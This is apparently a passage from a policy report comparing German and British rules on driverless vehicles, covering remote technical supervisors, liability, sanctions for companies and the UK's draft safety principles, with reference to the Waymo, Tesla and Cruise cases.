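| Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) | Test the vehicle and grant its operating permit; approve later changes; monitor vehicles in service and withdraw permits |
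| State authority | Decide whether the operating area is suitable and the keeper has the necessary staff and equipment; withdraw approval if not |

The KBA has considerable power over the designer. Manufacturers must give it access to software and algorithms on request and get its approval for any change to a vehicle before putting the change into use. The software release that led Waymo's taxis to pass school buses would presumably have needed such approval, though the KBA might not have found the fault. Requiring approval could also have delayed the repair.

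The KBA and the state authorities apply different safety standards. The KBA may grant a permit only if operating the vehicle neither impairs traffic nor endangers life and limb. A state authority approving an area asks whether the vehicle would endanger people significantly more than ordinary local traffic does. No moving vehicle can meet the KBA's standard literally, so in practice it must mean passing the tests. In the Bundesregierung's *Forschungs-, Technologie- und Transferstand beim autonomen Fahren in Deutschland* (2026), members of parliament asked how to compare driverless vehicles with human drivers. The government replied that a vehicle must show the required safety in every test case. On this approach, a good crash record would not make up for failing a test with a school bus. This protects people in the situations tested but provides little evidence of how safe the vehicle is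 in others.

### Who pays for the damage

Suppose the supervisor approves passing the lorry, and the taxi hits an oncoming cyclist. The taxi's keeper is liable even if nobody was at fault. The keeper's only defence is force majeure, which does not normally cover a software failure. The cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. For vehicles driving themselves, parliament doubled the maximum compensation for personal injury to 10 million euros.

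The supervisor is liable only for a negligent or deliberate breach of duty, such as approving the manoeuvre without looking at the video. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste point out that this is more lenient than the rule for human drivers, whom German law presumes to be at fault unless they prove otherwise.

The manufacturer is liable if a defect in the vehicle caused the crash, for instance if the software proposed the pass even though its sensors should have detected the cyclist. A new European directive defines software as a product, which had been in doubt, and member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

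German legal scholars disagree, at least in emphasis, about how much of the cost will reach the manufacturer. Stöber, Möller and Willmer, cited in a paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, expect the cost to shift increasingly from keepers and their insurers to manufacturers. Wern and Lenzen, cited in the same paper, observe that insurers often fail to recover their money from manufacturers because software faults are hard to prove and access to the data is limited. Wern and Lenzen's point seems stronger for now, because a manufacturer bears the cost of a bad proposal only if somebody can show that it was bad, and the cyclist, who has already been compensated, has little reason to try.

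### Time, information and the number of vehicles

Supervisors have a great advantage over the drivers in the Uber and Tesla cases because the vehicle is already stationary when it requests help, so they do not have to notice a danger and brake within a second or two. The Act also requires the vehicle to operate without constant monitoring, which people do badly. The pressure on supervisors comes from the queue behind the taxi and from other vehicles that need a decision.

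How great that pressure is depends on how many vehicles one person oversees, and neither the Act nor the regulation sets a number. The keeper has to show only that somebody can release manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicles at all times. Suppose each vehicle asks for help once every two hours and each request takes three minutes, including the investigation and the record. With 20 vehicles, the supervisor is busy for 30 minutes in every hour, and if requests arrive at random, about half of them come while another is still open. With 43 vehicles, Waymo's ratio of cars to assistants, the requests take more than 64 minutes an hour, which is impossible. If each vehicle asked only once in ten hours, the same 43 vehicles would take up about 13 minutes. (All these figures except the 43 are invented.)

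A legal maximum would therefore have to depend on how good the software is, which is a fair reason for leaving it out of the law. But supervisors' average workload doesn't show how bad the worst moments could be. A vehicle must enter the minimal-risk condition when it loses its radio connection, so a mobile network failure could stop a whole fleet at once. A state authority that approves an operating area should ask how the keeper would cope with that, as well as how busy the supervisors normally are.

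The supervisor relies on information from the vehicle, and the designer decides which camera views it sends, which manoeuvres it proposes and in what order. If the taxi proposes one way round the lorry and sends images of a clear road, most supervisors will probably agree, especially after a hundred similar requests that ended well. Their approval is then a weak check on the software, because they see the scene largely as the software presents it. The software also won't request approval if it fails to detect that it is about to break a rule.

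The regulation's requirements are meant to ensure that the person can judge for themselves. A technical supervisor needs a degree or technician's qualification in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering, a driving licence and training from the manufacturer. These requirements come close to the tracing condition. However, with the keeper's consent, the supervisor can delegate work to people without such a qualification, who may also release manoeuvres. They need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, a driving licence and, at least once a year, manufacturer training that ends with a practical test on simulated faults.

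### Whether approval protects the designer

The supervisor might become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the designer's choices. The German rules mostly prevent this where compensation is concerned, because the keeper's insurer pays and the supervisor is held to a lenient standard. But the supervisor can still be prosecuted for negligence, whereas British law gives the person in the driving seat an immunity.

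If the taxi injures the cyclist, prosecutors will find out who approved the manoeuvre and when. They will find it much harder to identify who chose the camera views or decided that the lorry had blocked the lane for long enough. The supervisor should be held responsible for approving the manoeuvre carelessly, but not for relying on camera views that didn't show the cyclist. To tell which had happened, investigators would need a record of exactly what the supervisor saw.

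The supervisor approves only the exceptional manoeuvre. The designer decides how much room the taxi leaves a cyclist, how closely it follows other vehicles and how fast it passes a school, subject to traffic law and the KBA's tests.

### Many trials and no regular service

In April 2026, nearly five years after parliament passed the amendment, the KBA told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste that no vehicle in Germany had a level 4 operating permit. Driverless vehicles were running in trials in many cities, and Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz aimed to launch robotaxis for business customers that year. In June, the inspection organisation TÜV completed a test drive with an automated minibus in Berlin. The Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Revolution im Nahverkehr* reports that such vehicles could enter service from 2028.

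In September, most projects in Germany were still trials or pilots, according to *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026). By then, countries including the United States and China had more than 8,000 commercial robotaxis in over 20 cities. Waymo had just announced that it would start testing in Munich and hoped to open a public service there in late 2027.

Bitkom complains that the step from trials to regular service has stalled, and objects to the daily test drive that every vehicle must make before starting work, among other things. Kizilirmak sees the slow start as an understandable result of a law that deliberately puts testing and proof of safety before rapid growth. Both could be right, but the supervisor is probably not the main obstacle. Studies and companies that the Wissenschaftliche Dienste reviewed mostly blame the lack of common international rules, without which manufacturers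 can't sell enough vehicles abroad to cover their costs. European small-series approval, an alternative to the German permit, is limited to 1,500 vehicles a year. Cost and demand matter too. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both had approval for level 3 systems but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because the systems were expensive and few customers wanted them.

The trials provide little evidence about whether human approval works. Under the regulation, a driverless vehicle on trial needs a technical supervisor on the spot who watches it constantly, and someone there must be able to override it. That person can see the lorry and the oncoming lane directly, whereas a supervisor in a control room would have to rely on a few camera views while overseeing twenty vehicles.

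## British law: a company answers for the driving

In Germany, a technical supervisor who carelessly approves a bad manoeuvre can be prosecuted. By contrast, the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives while it is driving itself. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives during that time. In late 2026, these parts of the Act still needed regulations before anyone could rely on this protection.

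### Why the driver stops being the driver

The Act resulted from a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend legal reforms. Their 2022 joint report proposed three new legal roles: a company responsible for each vehicle's automated driving, a person who sits at the wheel without driving, and an operator for vehicles that don't need such a person.

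A vehicle qualifies only if it passes the "self-driving test". Its makers must intend it to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally in the places and conditions it is meant for. Autonomous travel means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or the road to intervene immediately. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) bases the immunity on this test. It makes little sense to punish the person inside for not watching the road if the authorities have found that the car can drive lawfully without anyone doing so.

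Tesla's supervised system would fail the test however well it drove, because its driver has to monitor it. That driver keeps full responsibility under British law. Under the Act, two cars could therefore make the same mistake at the same junction with a driver facing prosecution in only one of them. But the Act prevents a company from claiming that its car drives itself while leaving the blame with the customer.

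The Law Commissions also advised that a flexible range of non-criminal sanctions would be quicker and more proportionate than prosecution, which is expensive and has uncertain results. The Waymo and Uber cases support this advice. A company can correct a fault in every car it has on the road, whereas punishing one person affects only that person's driving.

### Three roles and their penalties

The Act calls the company the authorised self-driving entity. The person in the driving seat is the user-in-charge only while an authorised feature that requires one is driving. A licensed no-user-in-charge operator must oversee the journeys of vehicles that need nobody at the wheel. One company can be both the authorised entity and the operator, as Waymo presumably would be.

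| | Authorised self-driving entity | User-in-charge | Licensed operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Keep the vehicle able to pass the self-driving test | Stay fit to drive and take over when the vehicle demands it | Detect and respond to problems during journeys |
| Protection | No notice or fine for a violation caused wholly by the operator's breach of its licensing rules | Commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives | Not automatically liable for a traffic violation |
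| Penalties | Orders to fix faults or compensate people, fines, loss of authorisation | Ordinary driving penalties when the immunity does not apply | Orders, fines, and loss of licence if the regulations provide for it |

The company and the operator must both be of good repute, financially sound and competent. For the company, financial standing includes being able to pay for software updates throughout a vehicle's life. According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the operator's tasks include keeping vehicles roadworthy and dealing with breakdowns.

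The user-in-charge must hold a licence, be sober, stay awake and remain in the driving seat, but does not have to watch the road. The department expects that users will be able to watch the car's built-in screen, which will switch off when the vehicle prompts them to drive. Holding a phone remains illegal.

Parliament kept some severe penalties for people who misuse these vehicles. Someone who runs a driverless vehicle without an authorised feature or a licensed operator can go to prison for up to two years, or for life if the vehicle kills somebody. A user-in-charge can also go to prison for life for causing a death by engaging the system when the vehicle is obviously in a dangerous state.

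### A red light with somebody at the wheel

Suppose a woman is watching a film on her car's built-in screen while an authorised feature drives her through a town at 30 mph. The software misreads a red light and drives the car through it.

The car has committed a "traffic infraction", which the Act defines as anything that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. The comparison assumes that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind. This assumption makes no difference at a red light, because a driver who failed to notice the signal is still guilty.

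The woman commits no offence, but if prosecutors charge her, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at that moment. She therefore depends on the vehicle's record of when the software was driving. The draft international rules would require vehicles to store these times.

She could lose her immunity if the car had issued a request to take over, which the Act calls a transition demand. The demand starts a period during which the car must keep driving safely and legally, and her immunity normally ends when that period does. But the car must also deal safely with a user who fails to respond. If it breached that requirement by continuing through the red light, she would keep her immunity. Once she has produced enough evidence of such a breach to raise the issue, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

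Under the Act, a driver is also not guilty of running the light if the car hands back control too late for a careful and competent driver to stop, such as one second before the junction. In Tesla's American cases, by contrast, the regulator treats the driver as responsible throughout, even while it investigates whether attentive drivers had time to react.

The Act doesn't set the length of the transition period. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping sets a minimum of 10 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph covers about 134 metres. Calvert and colleagues cite measurements in which some drivers took as long as 26 seconds to take over. Such drivers would lose their immunity before they were ready to drive, so 10 seconds is probably too short to be a fair minimum for everybody.

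The immunity also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the user chooses to walk away from the car. It doesn't protect a user who deliberately tampers with the vehicle to engage the system outside its authorised conditions.

China's draft traffic law of August 2026 would shift responsibility in a similar way, making manufacturers answer for violations committed while conditional automation (SAE's level 3) is engaged. The British Act places responsibility on whichever entity the authorisation names, which could be a software developer rather than the carmaker. The difference would matter for a planner such as Alpamayo, which one company trains and another installs.

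### The same red light with nobody at the wheel

If an empty taxi runs the light, there is no one inside who needs immunity, and the regulator has to decide whether to act against the company, the operator or both.

If the software misread a clearly visible signal, the company is responsible. If the operator ignored a licensing requirement to keep the cameras clean, and this was the whole cause, the regulator can issue notices only to the operator. But if the software could have detected that its view was blocked and drove on anyway, the operator's failure was only part of the cause, and the regulator can penalise both the company and the operator.

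The word "wholly" would have mattered if British law had applied in Austin, where a Waymo taxi passed a school bus after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. A separate operator employing that assistant might have broken its licensing rules, but the company behind the software would still have been responsible for letting the taxi proceed on a one-word reply.

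The Department for Transport expects the regulator to begin with advice and warnings, and to consider how serious the violation was, what caused it and whether it had happened before. If that isn't enough, the regulator can issue a compliance notice ordering the company to make similar violations less likely. It can also issue a redress notice ordering the company to make up for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to road users. With a monetary penalty notice, it can fine the company up to a maximum that ministers will set and may link to the company's turnover.

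The government can also legally restrict, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation after a single infraction, even if the operator alone caused it. California's notices to manufacturers also name the company, but carry no fine of their own.

The company can't avoid these sanctions by showing that its engineers worked carefully, because the infraction itself is enough to justify them. This gives the company a good reason to look for faults early, but whether that reason is strong enough depends on the size of the fines. A maximum of around $300, like Austin's tickets, would be pointless.

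### Prison for hiding a danger

Companies and their managers face the heaviest penalties for giving the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or for withholding information that the rules require. A company can receive an unlimited fine, and an individual can be imprisoned for up to five years. The maximum sentence rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures somebody.

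Regulations can require each company to nominate a person responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits one of the basic information offences, that person is guilty too unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are also guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

Cruise's failure to tell American regulators that its taxi had dragged a woman along the road could well fall under the basic offence. The 14-year maximum would apply only if, by saying nothing, the company concealed a risk that later injured someone else.

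These provisions partly meet the tracing condition of meaningful human control, because a named person must take responsibility for what the company tells the government. But that person doesn't answer for the manoeuvre. An engineer who gives a cyclist's safety too little weight, and a manager who approves the setting and reports it honestly, commit no information offence. The company may be fined even if nobody in it understood the trade-off well enough to defend it.

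The Act also provides for independent inspectors to establish the causes of incidents without assigning blame, as Britain's air, rail and marine investigators do. Engineers may speak more openly to an inspector who isn't trying to punish them.

### The careful and competent driver

A vehicle passes the self-driving test if it is "acceptably" safe. The Secretary of State for Transport must define this in a statement of safety principles, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The statement must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. The government can't authorise any vehicle until the statement takes effect.

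The Law Commissions asked people to choose between three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who is never at fault for a crash, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The Commissions left the decision to ministers. In a later government consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported the competent and careful standard and 39 per cent opposed it.

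In June 2026 the Department for Transport published its draft for consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at the minimum the Act allows, matching careful and competent drivers. The department argues that this is already well above average, because the average includes drunk, distracted and careless drivers. It also thinks that a higher standard would delay the technology and its safety benefits, and that nobody has defined one in a way that can be measured.

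The ten draft principles cover the vehicle's behaviour: obeying the law, controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, adapting to conditions, behaving predictably, improving safety for everyone, interacting safely with other road users and with emergency services, staying within the vehicle's limits, and suiting the country where it drives. Some respondents also wanted a principle on explainability, so that the public could understand why a vehicle behaved as it did. The department decided against this because it thinks other parts of the rules can deal with it better.

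### What a planner learns about courtesy and delay

A designer setting a planner's limits and weights would find some answers in the draft but would still have to make many of the judgements.

| Question for the planner | Guidance in the draft | Left to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| May it cross a solid line to pass a cyclist at 15 mph? | Obey traffic law and *The Highway Code* | Nothing: it must wait |
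| How much room should it leave a cyclist? | The same, plus special consideration for cyclists | How much more than the Code's minimum |
| May it make another driver brake when it changes lanes? | Be predictable and interact safely | How much braking is acceptable |
| How should it share risk between its occupants and others? | Minimise risk, with no disproportionate increase for any group | What counts as disproportionate |
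| What is a minute of delay worth? | None | The whole judgement |

The first principle goes further than the Act's definition of an infraction, because *The Highway Code* contains advice as well as law. A driver who passes 1.2 metres from a cyclist hasn't necessarily committed an offence, although the Code recommends at least 1.5. Under the draft, a vehicle that regularly left 1.2 metres could have trouble getting authorised. The draft would therefore give the designer a firmer figure than the Delft scoring program does.

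Courtesy appears mainly as predictability and consideration for people at risk. British law already makes it an offence to drive without reasonable consideration for others, so a planner that routinely forced other drivers to brake hard could commit infractions. When the effect on others is too slight to be an offence, the designer still chooses how heavily the planner penalises making somebody brake.

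None of the principles mentions the passenger's time or the smooth flow of traffic. A vehicle could satisfy all ten and still hesitate at every junction, as long as other drivers could predict the hesitation. One respondent warned that a standard higher than "careful and competent" might produce vehicles that other road users found too cautious. The Act lets the regulator order redress for "inconvenience or annoyance", but only after an infraction or a breach of the rules, so the regulator cannot order it when a vehicle holds people up lawfully.

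Local authorities may fill part of this gap, because companies need their consent to run taxi-like or bus-like services. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes traffic and congestion among the criteria for giving consent. A city is probably better placed to decide how much queuing it will accept than the people who set a national safety test.

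### Whether a harmless violation is still a violation

The Act defines legal driving as having "an acceptably low risk" of committing an infraction, so software that misreads one signal in several million might still pass. A feature like Tesla's rolling stop seems certain to fail, because it is designed to break the law every time its conditions are met.

The definition of an infraction doesn't mention harm, so showing that the junction was empty would not be a defence. The lack of harm could still reduce the sanction, because the regulator considers how serious an infraction was. But a designer who relied on that leniency would be asking the government to authorise a vehicle built to break the rules.

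In practice, the Act leaves exceptions to lawmakers. *The Highway Code* already allows drivers to cross a solid white line on a clear road to pass a stationary vehicle or a slow cyclist. An automated British taxi could therefore pass a broken-down lorry without the human approval that German law requires. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission also proposed a forum for collaboration on road rules, according to the summary of their report. That forum would be a sensible place to argue for more exceptions, because they could then apply to human drivers too.

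This approach works less well when safety and the law conflict. In Britain, a driver who crosses a red light to let an ambulance through generally commits an offence, yet an automated vehicle must also interact safely with emergency services. The draft doesn't rank its ten principles, so the designer has to put them in order, as in nuTonomy's rulebooks, before the planner can use them.

### Ways to measure careful driving

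The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it for lack of data. Suppose ordinary traffic has one fatal crash every 200 million miles. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to Tesla's rolling stops, a fleet would have to drive 600 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 1,000 taxis 12 years if each drove 50,000 miles a year. Collision figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a new vehicle.

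The department prefers to test behaviour, much as a driving examiner does. Two of its agencies have adapted the framework for human driving tests to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

Testing behaviour is practical, but it doesn't justify the department's inference that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. Waymo's taxis could have passed such a test in early August 2025 and begun driving past stopped school buses after the next software release. The department also cites a Waymo study of 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, which found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. That is the wrong comparison under the department's tenth principle, which sets the standard as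 British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

A companion document with the same title, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Many respondents wanted the government to count not only crashes but also near misses, harsh braking and broken traffic rules, which can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. Several companies said near misses were neither useful nor practical to measure. Another respondent noted that such figures would not usually be available for human drivers. This makes it hard to use near misses to compare automated vehicles with people, but a rise in near misses within one company's fleet still deserves attention.

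Many respondents also wanted every group of road users to become safer, not just road users on average. They mentioned motorcyclists and horse riders, whom sensors might handle badly. Of those who answered the question, 85 per cent supported a fairness principle, and the draft's sixth principle reflects it. Eleven safety and road-user groups responded. No disability groups did, though respondents worried that vehicles might fail to recognise wheelchair users.

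Industry mostly wanted Britain to avoid making its own rules. The trade association techUK, in *Call for Evidence* (2026), asked the government to bring the planned United Nations rules into British vehicle approval. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK, which represents the transport technology industry, supported the draft principles as "a strong and sensible foundation".

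The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems would set common approval requirements for the countries that apply it. In June 2026 the Department for Transport expected it to come into force in early 2027 if adopted. Manufacturers would need a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks, including monitoring vehicles in service and reporting what went wrong. They would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, and authorities would assess the test methods behind it. Vehicles would have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, a standard similar to Britain's. The draft sets no minimum time for handing control back to a person, so each manufacturer would have to justify its own.

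### What was in force by late 2026

The first working part of the Act concerned passenger services. Companies have been able to apply for permits to run these services since 15 May 2026, with the consent of the relevant local authorities and transport bodies. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* records that the section on civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules did not take effect with the rest. Applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later. In July, the law firm Simmons & Simmons reported in *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) that the first passenger services were due before the end of the year.

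From 7 January 2027, companies may not use terms such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market a vehicle to British customers unless it is officially recognised as able to drive itself. This appears to bar Tesla from using the name Full Self-Driving for a system that a driver has to supervise. The Act also bans marketing that is likely to mislead people in the same way without those words. The tracing condition requires drivers to understand their task, and some evidently did not despite Tesla's warnings. Both rules should help them do so.

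The consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, and the Department for Transport expects to have the full framework in place in the second half of 2027. A company's new legal responsibility for a vehicle's driving, and the accompanying immunity for the person at the wheel, apply only once the government has authorised the vehicle.
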